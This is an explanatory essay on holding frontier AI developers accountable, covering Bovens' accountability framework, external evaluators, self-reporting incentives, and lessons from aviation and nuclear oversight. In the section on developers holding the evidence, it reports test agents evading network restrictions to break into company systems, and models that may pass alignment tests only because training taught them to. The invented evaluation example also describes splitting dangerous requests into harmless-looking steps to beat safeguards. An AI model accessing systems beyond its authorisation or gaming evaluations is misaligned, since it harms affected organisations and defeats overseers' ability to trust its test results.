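# Accountability between frontier AI developers, external evaluators and deployers

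## What does it mean to hold an AI developer to account?

An actor is accountable to someone when it must explain its conduct to them, they can question and judge the explanation, and it may face consequences. In AI, the actors of most concern are frontier developers, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that train models at or near the current limit of capability. Businesses, governments and private users rely on these models for decisions that affect billions of people. The developers know far more than any of these users about how the models behave and what might go wrong.

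Developers volunteer much of what they tell outsiders. In September 2026 President Trump met the leaders of the major AI companies and unveiled a document in which executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA promised, among other things, to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported that the document signalled no government regulation for now. No law obliges a developer to submit to outside evaluation, and the European Union's AI Act only recommends it. Whether such a promise amounts to accountability depends on what the word means, and people use it very loosely.

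### Actor, forum, consequences

The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. In 1085 William I of England required the property holders of his realm to render a count of what they possessed, whereas rulers now answer to their subjects. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, tells this history in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), where he complains that the modern term resembles "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He proposes a narrow definition in which an actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a person, such as a superior or a journalist, or a body, such as a parliament, court or audit office. Bovens had European Union institutions in mind, but his definition is not limited to public bodies.

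*Two Concepts of Accountability* (Bovens, 2010) labels the phases of the relationship between an actor and the forum it answers to as informing, debating and consequences. The test for informing is whether the actor must give the forum information about its conduct. The test for debating is whether the forum can question the actor and argue with it, and the test for consequences is whether the forum's judgment can have formal or informal consequences.

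Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires consequences. Some would count a relationship as accountability once the forum has heard the account and judged it. Bovens insists on the possibility of a sanction, even if the forum never uses it, because without that possibility the actor is merely handing over information. He writes "consequences" instead of "sanctions" partly because ombudsmen in many countries secure redress without being able to punish anyone, and partly because a forum may also reward. Consequences range from fines to a ruined reputation, and they may come from a body other than the forum. For example, an audit office can expose waste but cannot end it, so parliament presses the minister, who presses the agency. This chain matters for AI because the people best placed to find a fault usually have no power to make anyone fix it.

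Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, finds the same parts in clause 61 of Magna Carta, which let any four of twenty-five elected barons bring a complaint to the king and claim redress, backed by the threat of force. Kun also notes that writers on AI accountability tend to focus on the request for information and the reply, and often leave out the debate. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for applications built on language models, adds the standards against which the forum judges, which Bovens leaves mostly implicit. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, holds that the parties must first agree who owes an account to whom, for what and by which standards, and that the actor must then be able to give it. He adds that accountability can check conduct against a standard but cannot supply the standard. This is a serious limit in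 frontier AI, where few settled standards exist.

### What accountability is not

Transparency is the most common substitute for accountability. A developer that publishes two hundred pages of test results is being transparent, and a forum will need those pages to hold it to account, but publishing them does not give anyone the right to question the developer. Control is broader than accountability. It includes orders, subsidies and laws that steer conduct in advance, whereas accountability works through explanation after the fact, although an actor that expects hard questions will often change its conduct beforehand.

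A person is responsible for an event if their connection to it makes praise or blame fitting. Someone can be accountable without being responsible in this sense. Lechterman cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who holds that a person may have to answer for what a subordinate, a pet or a machine did without being to blame for it. Developers are often in this position, since a model may do things that nobody at the company intended.

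Legal liability is one possible consequence, imposed by a court. Bovens considers courts the least ambiguous forums because they judge by detailed legal standards. But a developer can owe its customers an explanation for something that breaks no law, and a company can meet a liability by settling a lawsuit without giving any account of its conduct.

Accountability can also mean either a virtue or a mechanism. People who call a company "accountable" often mean that it is open, responsive and willing to own its mistakes. Bovens accepts this use of the word but considers it a poor basis for analysis, since standards of good behaviour vary with the role and the period. Studying accountability as a mechanism means looking at whether a forum exists, what it can ask and what consequences can follow. Bovens illustrates the contrast with a debate from around 1940 over what makes civil servants behave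 well. Carl Friedrich relied on their sense of responsibility and professional standards, while Herman Finer wanted a system of correction and punishment, up to dismissal. Bovens thinks each was partly right, because a forum needs some idea of good conduct to judge by, and that idea has little effect if nobody can call an official to account for falling short.

Accountability also has different purposes: giving citizens control over those who act for them, checking abuses of power, and making organisations learn from their errors.

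### Who can demand an account from whom

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best available. The model's developer is the company that trained it or significantly extended what it can do. A deployer uses the model in its own product, service or operations, such as a bank running a chatbot or a hospital summarising patient notes. Most developers are also deployers, but many deployers don't develop models and depend on what the developer tells them.

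External evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test its models or examine its safety practices. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, is among the best known. Their authority usually comes from an agreement with the developer, which decides whether to give them access, and a few now have staff embedded inside the companies. Governments can do more. Government testing bodies in Britain and the United States have examined models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed, and legislatures can make requests to developers legally binding. Investors can withhold money and insurers can refuse cover, and some insurers already exclude harms from AI. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, doubt that finance does much to hold developers to account at present, saying that investors can take risk into account but more often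 reward speed.

The public includes people who never chose to use an AI system but may still be harmed by one. It has the widest interest in holding developers to account, but the weakest means of doing so. Bovens questions whether reporting to the public at large is a full accountability mechanism, since the public often has no settled way to pass judgment or impose consequences. It usually has to make its demands through the press, legislators or courts.

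Bovens sorts accountability relations by the source of the obligation. Accountability is vertical when a court or ministry stands above the actor and can compel it to give an account, and horizontal when the actor answers to the public because it feels it ought to. Diagonal accountability lies in between, as when an inspector or ombudsman has little power of its own but reports to someone who has plenty. Outside evaluators of AI look like diagonal forums in that they do an inspector's work, but they do it mostly by invitation and often have no minister or parliament to report to.

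A deployer may demand an account from the developer and also owe one to its own customers. People also misunderstand each other when they have different accountability relationships in mind. Lechterman gives the example of the World Bank, which researchers found remarkably accountable to the governments that authorise it but remarkably unaccountable to the people its decisions affect. An AI company could likewise report diligently to its investors while remaining unaccountable to the people its decisions affect.

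### Tests and documents

Accounts of AI safety come in a few standard forms. A model evaluation tests what a model can do (help with hacking, for instance) or whether it misbehaves. Researchers give the model questions or staged situations and analyse its responses. In an audit, which is broader, an independent party uses non-public information to check the developer's claims and practices against a stated standard. A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a new model. It usually includes evaluation results, but can give little detail about how the developer reached them.

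A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a danger threshold. Several companies have published one since 2023. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour by the models. A risk report is a developer's argument, with evidence, about how much danger its models pose. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing redacted risk reports that explain how its models might cause harm, what protections are in place and whether the benefits justify the risk. The company also aims to have outsiders review these reports.

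All of these except the audit can be entirely the developer's own work. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI welcomed the transparency that the risk reports add but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found discretionary language and deferred commitments in the frameworks. These give a company flexibility while it learns about a new subject, but they make it harder for an outsider to establish whether the company kept its word.

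### One claim, followed through

An invented developer, Larkfield, releases a model and claims in its system card that the safeguards reliably block requests for help in making biological weapons. The evidence is an internal evaluation in which the model refused 990 of 1,000 dangerous requests. A software company wants to build the model into a product for university laboratories, and an invented non-profit evaluator, the Tern Institute, has agreed to check the claim.

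In the information phase, Tern needs more than the figure of 99 per cent. It needs to know who wrote the thousand requests, whether Larkfield tested the version it released, whether anyone tried long conversations as well as single questions, what the ten failures contained, and whether an earlier round of tests had gone worse. If Larkfield publishes nothing, Tern cannot begin to hold it to account. In May 2025, Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* recorded two such cases: Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety results, and OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 with no system card. During those weeks, outsiders could not tell whether Google had tested its model for dangerous capabilities.

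Suppose Larkfield does supply the details. Tern runs its own tests and gets useful answers in 30 of 100 attempts by breaking a dangerous request into harmless-looking steps. Larkfield objects that its public service runs an extra filter, which Tern's test access lacked. Tern repeats the tests with the filter on, and the figure falls to 12. Tern's first figure was too high for the product people actually use, and Larkfield's "reliably" was too generous. Without this exchange, the laboratory-software company would have had two incompatible figures and no way to choose between them, and it might have cancelled because of the 30 or trusted the 99.

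An exchange like this takes time that real evaluators seldom have. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to evaluate the Astra model before release, but disclosed that it received four. According to the voluntary standard SecureBio was reporting against, independent evaluations often need at least twenty. In four days, Tern would probably have got no further than the 30.

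Suppose now that the consequences phase fails. Tern publishes its finding of 12 in 100, but nobody at Larkfield has to reply, no regulator receives the report, and the software company has already signed a contract with no clause about safety claims. Larkfield has provided information, and Tern has questioned it and reached a judgement, but neither the sentence in the system card nor the model on sale changes. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe this as answerability without accountability, since a record of who made each decision achieves little if it cannot change anything. They write that at most laboratories today, an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything.

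The break can be repaired without giving Tern the power to halt a release. The software company could have insisted on a right to suspend use until Larkfield answered adverse findings in writing. A regulator could receive the report and demand a response. A statute could penalize Larkfield for breaking its promise, as California's SB 53 does when a developer violates commitments in its own public framework. The consequence might be as mild as Larkfield rewriting the sentence, repairing the filter and inviting Tern back. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the number of decisions that changed after a challenge is a better measure of control than the number of decisions stopped. They also want any review to judge a decision by what people knew at the time, because judging by results alone leads some surgeons to refuse the sickest patients to keep their death rates low.

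### The developer holds the evidence

Tern could do its work only because Larkfield let it. Larkfield controls the test records, the unreleased versions of the model and the messages in which staff discussed the ten failures, and it employs the people who ran the evaluation. Every forum depends to some degree on what the actor discloses, but a court can order disclosure and an evaluator generally cannot. Brundage and colleagues report that developers grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. An outsider with only public material often cannot tell under what conditions a company ran a test, or whether it softened or withheld a bad result.

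Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A full account of how a model's safeguards fail would help people trying to defeat them, and details of training methods would help rivals. But a forum may need the same facts to hold the developer to account. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators publish, for fear of losing trade secrets, and that information companies regard as secret can also bear on a model's risk. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions with evaluators, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

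Developers also have a commercial interest in judging their own products safe enough to sell, because they compete on speed and market position. Brundage and colleagues describe the resulting pressure on safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early. Anthropic partly concedes the point in its own policy, writing that the best arrangement would probably have third parties determine which developers' safety arguments are adequate.

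Even a candid developer may not know the answer. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and that a model may score well on alignment tests only because training taught it to pass them. A company can also miss evidence in its own records. Between May and July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI got round network restrictions and broke into parts of the company's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, engineers had noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. After OpenAI disclosed the episode, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and found three cases, later four, in which its models had accessed real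 organisations' systems without authorisation. An outsider would have had no right to search those transcripts and little reason to ask about them.

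## How does accountability for learning differ from command and control?

A forum that wants an AI developer to learn from its failures has to behave differently from one that wants to catch the developer breaking a rule. *Does Public Accountability Work?* (Bovens, Schillemans and 't Hart, 2008) distinguishes three purposes that accountability serves in government. Its study of Dutch public agencies shows how an arrangement can serve one purpose well and the others badly.

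### Control, restraint and learning

The democratic purpose is popular control. Voters hand power to representatives, representatives to ministers, and ministers to ministries and agencies, and each needs to know how the recipient used it. Accountability serves this purpose if elected bodies find out what officials are doing and can make them change course. The constitutional purpose is to prevent abuse of power, which requires a forum, such as a court or an audit office, that can investigate and impose sanctions heavy enough to deter abuse. The learning purpose is to make organisations better at delivering what they promised. Bovens and colleagues describe the constitutional purpose as keeping "the bastards honest" and the learning purpose as keeping them "smart and sharp".

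A private AI company is outside the chain of delegation from voters to government agencies, so it is subject to democratic control mainly through legislation. The constitutional and learning purposes of accountability apply more directly, since an evaluator can try to expose misconduct at a company or help it find its mistakes.

To judge whether an arrangement produces learning, Bovens and colleagues put three questions:

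1. Does it give the actor, its clients and other important outsiders an accurate, timely and clear diagnosis of how the actor is performing?
2. Does it keep them talking about that diagnosis in a way that affects what the actor does?
3. Is the forum strong enough that the actor anticipates its judgement, yet safe enough that the actor drops its defences and adopts the lessons?

It is hard to make accountability both strong and safe, because fear of a forum gives people a reason to look for errors but also to hide them. Bovens and 't Hart (2005), in *Evaluating public accountability*, explain why some fear is useful. Having to give an account makes officials stop and connect past results with future plans, and possible sanctions push them to look for better methods. A televised inquiry can also make officials who are not under investigation rethink their policies.

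Accountability for learning includes consequences, as command and control does. Under command and control, a penalty succeeds if it punishes a breach and deters the next one, but under accountability for learning it succeeds only if conduct improves. A penalty that leads everyone to stop writing things down therefore fails as accountability for learning, even if the firm deserved it.

### Eight Dutch boards

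In the Netherlands, agencies that operate at arm's length from ministers often have a board of oversight. The minister appoints the members, who must judge independently, approve major decisions and advise the agency's managers. Bovens and colleagues studied eight of these boards, interviewing about 40 people who sat on them or worked for the agencies or parent ministries. The boards met roughly every two months and saw major plans before the minister did, while the plans could still be influenced. Most interviewees described the discussions as open and respectful. Managers took the boards seriously, partly because of the members' reputations and partly because the boards had access to the minister.

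The boards did much less to support democratic control or prevent abuse. They could demand access to an agency's administration and buildings, and some could question employees behind closed doors, but they hardly ever used these powers. When an agency quarrelled with its minister, the board tended to take the agency's side. One board formally advised management to negotiate hard over funding. In 2004 the press and then parliament attacked the social security agency UWV for the cost of its new head office. The director had to leave, and the minister asked the board in a public letter why it had not prevented the spending. The board had approved general guidelines for the move but never monitored how management carried them out.

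The article rates the boards well on learning, but its evidence for this is weaker than its evidence for the failures. It is mostly participants' opinions of their own meetings, and the study did not measure whether the agencies performed better. Managers may simply like a forum whose advice, as one interviewee put it, "usually strengthens what we already do". The head office affair also suggests that a trusted adviser can miss errors that a more suspicious inspector would have caught, including errors the agency needed to learn from. An evaluator who works inside an AI company could gradually become less suspicious and miss errors too.

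The 2008 article also presented learning as one of the main concerns of research on accountability. Schillemans, who co-wrote it, tested that claim in *The Public Accountability Review* (2013), which covered 210 papers from six disciplines, and concluded that it was inaccurate. Very few of the papers dealt explicitly with learning, and Schillemans and his co-authors had written some of those. About 64.5 per cent dealt with deficits, situations in which those who should hold an actor to account can no longer do so. Anyone who recommends accountability for learning to AI companies has little accountability research to draw on and has to rely on studies of regulation instead.

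### Fixed rules and the alternatives

Under command and control, a regulator writes specific rules, inspectors check that firms follow them, and firms that break them pay a penalty. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes two common kinds of rule. A technology rule tells firms what equipment or method to use. A performance rule sets a result, such as a maximum exposure of workers to a chemical, and lets firms choose how to achieve it. Technology rules suit an industry whose firms are similar and change slowly, while performance rules need a result that government can measure at reasonable cost. Where one of these conditions holds, fixed rules have the advantage that firms know what they must do and a breach is fairly easy to prove.

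Coglianese and Lazer see a strong case for management-based regulation where firms vary widely and results are hard to measure. This approach requires each firm to study its own risks, plan how to control them and, usually, carry out the plan. One of their examples is food safety. American meat inspectors traditionally examined carcasses by sight and smell, which is a poor way to find microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture issued rules that made meat and poultry processors map their production, identify each point at which they could control a hazard, set a limit for that point, monitor it, and correct the cause whenever a reading exceeded the limit. The firm chooses the limits and methods, and inspectors can see the plan and records and take their own samples.

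Whether a firm will study its risks honestly depends on what it expects to find. Coglianese and Lazer imagine a firm that sees a 10 per cent chance that planning will reveal a saving of $1 million. The expected gain is $100,000, so the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that planning will reveal a problem that the regulator would force the firm to fix for $2 million, the expected result becomes a loss of $100,000, and the firm would rather not plan.

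A duty to fix every problem one finds can discourage looking for problems. One view is that most cases therefore need penalties both for failing to plan and for failing to act on the plan. A lighter Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals requires firms to plan reductions but not to carry them out. About 80 per cent of the facilities in one survey reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. That is encouraging, but this approach works only for changes that also pay for themselves.

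Sabel and Zeitlin (2011), in *Experimentalism in Transnational Governance*, go further and treat the goals themselves as provisional. In what they call experimentalist governance, central and local bodies, together with outsiders who have a stake, agree on broad goals and ways to measure progress. Local bodies have wide discretion over how to pursue the goals, but in return they must report regularly and take part in a peer review that compares their results with those of others who tried different means. The participants periodically revise the goals, measures and procedures based on the review. The United Nations convention on disability rights works partly in this way. It sets open-ended goals such as "reasonable accommodation", and a conference of governments and other interested parties reviews its operation each year using comparable national data. Sabel and Zeitlin intend this approach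 for problems whose solutions people can define only while pursuing them, and for settings where no single actor can impose its own answer.

Responsive regulation is mainly about when to be gentle and when to be tough. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite argue for combining persuasion with sanctions. The regulator arranges its options as a pyramid, from advice and warnings at the base to measures such as the loss of a licence at the top. It starts at the base and climbs only when gentler measures fail. Braithwaite explains in *Responsive regulation* that firms cooperate at the base because they know the regulator can climb. He also insists on involving a third party, such as a public interest group, because he expects industry money to capture and corrupt a regulator that deals only with business. Regulators of Australian nursing homes had such a pyramid in the 1980s.

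### Does fast-changing AI favour the alternatives?

*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) argues that AI is well suited to management-based regulation. The same general-purpose model can write code, draft letters and do research, so a regulator cannot list its uses or dangers in advance, and developers keep changing it. Fixed rules can also backfire. If a law forbids developers to use any data on race, a model may still learn to discriminate by using postcodes that correlate with race, and the ban may stop the developer from detecting this. *Experimentalist governance* (2012) argues more broadly that rising volatility and uncertainty are overwhelming command-and-control regulation in many fields.

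Suppose a regulator had turned the biology evaluation of Larkfield, an invented developer, into a rule that every model must refuse 99 per cent of a fixed list of dangerous requests. Larkfield would have passed, but the rule would not have covered the Tern Institute's trick of splitting a request into harmless-looking steps. By the time the regulator had added that trick to the list, users would probably have found another. A duty to keep searching for ways round the safeguards, record them and fix them would have stayed useful for longer.

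The main objection is that learning without sanctions lets the developer set its own terms. It can choose which risks to study, write thresholds it expects to meet, and describe any retreat as a lesson from experience. The safety frameworks that companies publish lend some support to this objection because they contain so much discretionary language. They include the local discretion in Sabel and Zeitlin's design but lack most of its other elements. Each company largely writes its own goals, and no compulsory peer review compares results across companies.

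Scholars who favour flexible regulation mostly accept the objection. Coglianese and Lazer hold that management-based regulation will succeed only if government can raise either the chance of detecting non-compliance or the cost of it. A regulator that cannot judge a firm's planning will get plans that minimise the firm's costs. They cite a 2002 finding by the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, that meat inspectors typically lacked the expertise to evaluate firms' plans. Sabel and Zeitlin make discretion conditional on reporting and review. Coglianese and Crum suggest that regulators could inspect a developer's documentation and training information, and could require advance approval of its plans where a type of system has a bad record. Under this approach, a firm can choose how to control its risks but must show the regulator how it does so.

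Management-based strategies have a mixed record in other industries. Coglianese and Crum cite studies that found less toxic air pollution in American states with planning laws, and less foodborne illness after food safety rules took effect. But Coglianese and Nash concluded in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* (2005) that the results were unlikely to be significant or reliable enough for such strategies to be the mainstay of environmental protection. The case for using them on AI therefore rests more on the weakness of the alternatives than on proven success.

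Catastrophic risks further weaken the case for accountability for learning. Responsive regulation depends on repeated dealings, because the regulator uses each response to decide whether to escalate to stronger enforcement. When a meat processor ships a bad batch, both the company and its regulator usually get another chance. If a single failure could be catastrophic, a regulator that starts with advice may never get to use anything stronger. A few dangers may therefore need fixed limits from the start, even if the limits are crude.

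Regulators often combine the two approaches. American food law relies on firms' own plans but also sets limits on salmonella and *E. coli*, and the European Union's AI Act bans some uses outright while requiring continuous risk management for others. Coglianese and Crum accept fixed rules where the danger is specific and well understood. For example, a rule could require a chatbot to give details of a crisis line when a user asks for methods of self-harm. A duty to report serious failures could also be a fixed rule, because outsiders cannot learn from a failure that the developer conceals.

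### When does it pay to report a failure?

Suppose Larkfield discovers that a faulty update switched off its biology filter for a week. Reporting the failure will cost the company 30 units of money, half in a fine and half in repairs and lost customers. If it conceals the failure and the regulator finds out, it will lose 100 in total. With a 20 per cent chance of detection, concealment costs 20 on average, so Larkfield keeps quiet. If the chance rises to 60 per cent, concealment costs 60 on average, so Larkfield reports the failure.

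Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, state the condition in general form. Let *r* be the sanction for an actor that reports, *s* the sanction for one that stays silent and gets caught, and *p* the probability of getting caught. The actor reports if and only if

*r* ≤ *p* × *s*.

This assumes an actor that cares only about average cost. A risk-averse company would accept a certain loss somewhat larger than the average to avoid the risk of a very large one.

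A regulator that wants more reports can be lenient. If it waives Larkfield's fine, reporting costs the company only 15 in repairs and lost customers. That is less than the expected cost of concealment at the lower chance of detection, which is 20, so the company reports. But if that chance falls to 10 per cent, concealment costs only 10, and even a complete amnesty fails because the regulator cannot waive the lost customers. The same happens if the chance of detection stays at 20 per cent but the loss from getting caught falls from 100 to 50. Leniency therefore encourages reporting only when the company expects concealment to cost more.

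The penalty must also be one that the forum will impose, because even a severe penalty gives a developer no reason to report if nobody ever imposes it. Schillemans mentions three doctoral projects at Utrecht University that found the problem in practice was often the forum. It did not use its sanctions or the accountability mechanisms available to it, and it did not care very much about the task it had delegated.

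Too much leniency weakens the incentive to prevent harm. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, an actor deciding whether to risk a harmful act expects to take the cheaper option afterwards, confession or concealment. Suppose Larkfield's filter is sure to fail unless the company spends 18 on a better release check. If the regulator waives the whole fine, a failure that Larkfield confesses costs it 15, so skipping the check is cheaper. If the regulator charges a fine of 5, confession costs 20, the same as concealment at a 20 per cent chance of detection. Buying the check is then cheaper than either, and if Larkfield doesn't buy it, the company has no reason to prefer concealment to confession.

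Kaplow and Shavell prove that the best scheme sets *r*, the penalty for a violation that is self-reported, exactly equal to *p* × *s*, the probability of being caught times the penalty for a violation that is not reported. If *r* is higher, nobody reports, and if it is lower, the regulator is paying for more inspection than it needs to get reports.

In the model, self-reporting also benefits society by reducing the number of inspections needed. If there are 100 firms, 40 of which have had a failure, a regulator that inspects one firm in five carries out 20 inspections without self-reporting. If those 40 firms report, the regulator inspects one in five of the other 60, or 12 firms, and a firm that stays silent still faces the same risk as before. The model's best probability of inspection is always above zero, even once reports are coming in, because firms would have no reason to report without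 inspections.

For frontier AI, the chance of detection is probably low when a failure leaves traces only in the company's own records. The model also depends on actors knowing what they have done. OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised traffic but did not at first understand it, and a penalty for concealment cannot make a company report something it has not recognised. Companies therefore need a duty to look for failures as well as a duty to report them. An employee who notices a failure may also fear their boss more than the regulator, which is one reason for confidential reporting channels like those in aviation.

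### Too much accountability

If better detection brings in more reports, every additional evaluator and questionnaire might seem to help. But officials in many countries complain of having too many forums to answer to. University administrators, for example, face one assessment after another, each with its own forms, preparatory meetings, draft reports and follow-up, and all of it takes time from teaching and research. From such complaints Bovens and colleagues derive four marks of accountability overload:

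- The demands on the actor's time and energy are extraordinarily high.
- Many of the criteria contradict one another.
- The standards go far beyond good practice, both the actor's own and that of comparable bodies.
- The standards encourage the actor to pursue the measure instead of the goal, or to subvert the process.

They took the complaints at face value to define the problem and did not try to establish how common it is. They say too little accountability has historically been the greater worry. That is surely still true of AI, but a developer could face too much and too little accountability at once. For example, five evaluators might send its safety staff overlapping questionnaires in the week before a release, even though none of the evaluators had the right to see the incident log.

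Some scholars describe an "accountability trap", in which an actor that is assessed more often and more intensely gets better at meeting its assessors' requirements without necessarily getting better at its job. AI developers can fall into this trap unusually directly, because they can train a model on the kinds of question the evaluator asks. Suppose Tern tries the same 100 multi-step attacks on Larkfield's model every year. Larkfield trains its filter on them, and the number that succeed falls from 12 to none, but attacks worded differently succeed as often as before. Larkfield need not have cheated, since Tern wanted it to repair known faults. Tern could write new attacks each year, but then a change in the score might mean only that the new attacks were harder or easier, and Tern would struggle to tell whether the safeguards had improved.

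## When has learning-based oversight worked in aviation and nuclear power, and when has it failed?

The American aviation and nuclear power industries have both used learning-based oversight alongside ordinary regulation since the 1970s. Each adopted it after a serious accident, and each has since had failures that show when it does not work.

### A confidential channel for pilots

In December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early on the approach to Dulles Airport outside Washington and hit a mountain. Everyone on board died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and survived. The United pilots told their company, which warned its other pilots but had no way to warn other airlines. NASA's *ASRS* traces the Aviation Safety Reporting System to this gap.

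The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, realised that pilots would not confess to the body that could suspend their licences. It therefore asked NASA, which has no enforcement role, to collect and analyse safety reports, and NASA began in April 1976. Anyone can report a mistake, near miss or hazard, including pilots, controllers, flight attendants and mechanics. The programme's staff include retired controllers and mechanics, and active and retired pilots. NASA bars them from also working for the FAA or an airline.

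According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days, and one may telephone the sender for details. They delete everything that could identify the people involved. NASA stamps the strip of the form that bears the sender's name and returns it as proof of filing, without keeping a copy. It eventually destroys the original report. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) states that there has been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

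The FAA promises not to use these reports for enforcement, but it may learn of a violation in another way, for instance from radar. It can then record the violation, but it waives any fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot reported it within ten days of committing or discovering it, and the FAA had not found another violation by the same pilot in the previous five years. The waiver excludes crimes, accidents and incompetence, and NASA forwards reports of crimes and accidents with the names attached. These terms satisfy the condition for self-reporting, since a report does the pilot very little harm and a pilot who stays silent has a real chance of getting caught.

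When a report reveals a hazard, NASA sends an alert to whoever can fix it, but it cannot order a repair. In 2023 one alert prompted Los Angeles airport to promise a larger and better-placed painted cross on pavement that pilots might mistake for a taxiway. Another led the FAA to correct charts with conflicting information about a holding pattern. By the end of that year NASA had received 2,068,784 reports and sent 7,436 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. It also publishes a monthly newsletter of lessons and a searchable database of reports with the names removed.

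The voluntary reports that NASA collects are useful for explaining why someone made a mistake, which radar cannot record, but they are a poor measure of how often mistakes happen because NASA cannot treat them as a representative sample. The number of reports fell by nearly 40 per cent between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, but this does not mean that each flight had become safer.

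It is also hard to say how many accidents the system has prevented. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which looked to other dangerous industries for lessons, reported that major airline accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, even though flights increased at least tenfold. But the reporting system did not exist for about the first two decades of that period. Manufacturers also had a strong commercial reason to improve safety, since only 20 per cent of Americans were willing to fly in the 1950s.

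### Warnings without a response

On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The Associated Press's *Pilots have reported repeated close calls similar to fatal collision* found scores of pilots' warnings about close calls there in NASA's database, going back two decades. In one, from May 2024, a helicopter had passed 300 feet below an airliner whose pilot never saw it.

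The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate airlines, found much more evidence of the danger. Its chair told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) that airline pilots had filed 85 reports of close calls with helicopters through their companies' programmes between February 2020 and October 2024. Position data also showed that airplanes and helicopters came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other about 390 times a month.

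Between June 2022 and May 2025, an automated FAA system flagged 874 events around the airport as possible risks. The staff who reviewed them classified none as a near midair collision. They focused mostly on whether anyone had broken a rule, and did not usually search for voluntary reports of the same event. They were thus still taking a command-and-control approach within a system designed for learning. Controllers at the airport had also identified the danger and proposed moving or removing the nearby stretch of helicopter route, but they met resistance higher up in the FAA.

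The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's failure to review the available data and act on recommendations among the causes. Helicopter operators were largely unaware that they had been setting off collision alarms in airliners. When one operator found out, it changed its procedures. People had reported the hazard for years, but some of those who could have reduced it did not receive the reports, and others did not act on them.

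### Nuclear operators inspect each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, in addition to obeying strict government rules. That December the utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit that they fund and whose board is mostly their chief executives. Every American nuclear operator has belonged to it since.

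According to the oil spill commission, in about 2010 INPO sent a team of around 20 people to inspect each plant every two years. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were staff of other utilities who joined for that one inspection. They studied the plant's data for two weeks, spent two weeks on site and then wrote up their findings. INPO shared useful lessons with the whole industry after removing the plant's name.

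The grades ran from 1, the best, to 5, which meant problems serious enough to trigger a shutdown. Once a year INPO's president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and revealed every plant's grade. An executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain it then and there, and other executives might offer to lend staff. At dinner, in front of a larger audience, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1. The industry's insurer could also see the grades and charged better plants lower premiums. A utility that left INPO would probably have lost its insurance.

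This arrangement was both strong and safe, a combination that Bovens and colleagues consider difficult to achieve. Executives faced people whose opinion they valued and who understood the technology, but their grades were not made public. They also had a selfish reason to help the weakest plant, because Three Mile Island had shown that one operator's accident could damage them all. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, whose title refers to this predicament, gives a largely favourable account of the utilities' self-regulation.

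Government enforcement backed up peer pressure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could close a plant, and confidentiality did not protect a utility that broke federal rules. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2025) explains that INPO first tells the utility about a reportable problem, but must make sure the NRC learns of it if the utility does not report it. The NRC also kept its own inspectors. GAO, the congressional auditor, found no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections, although the NRC sometimes issued no safety notice when INPO had already alerted the industry.

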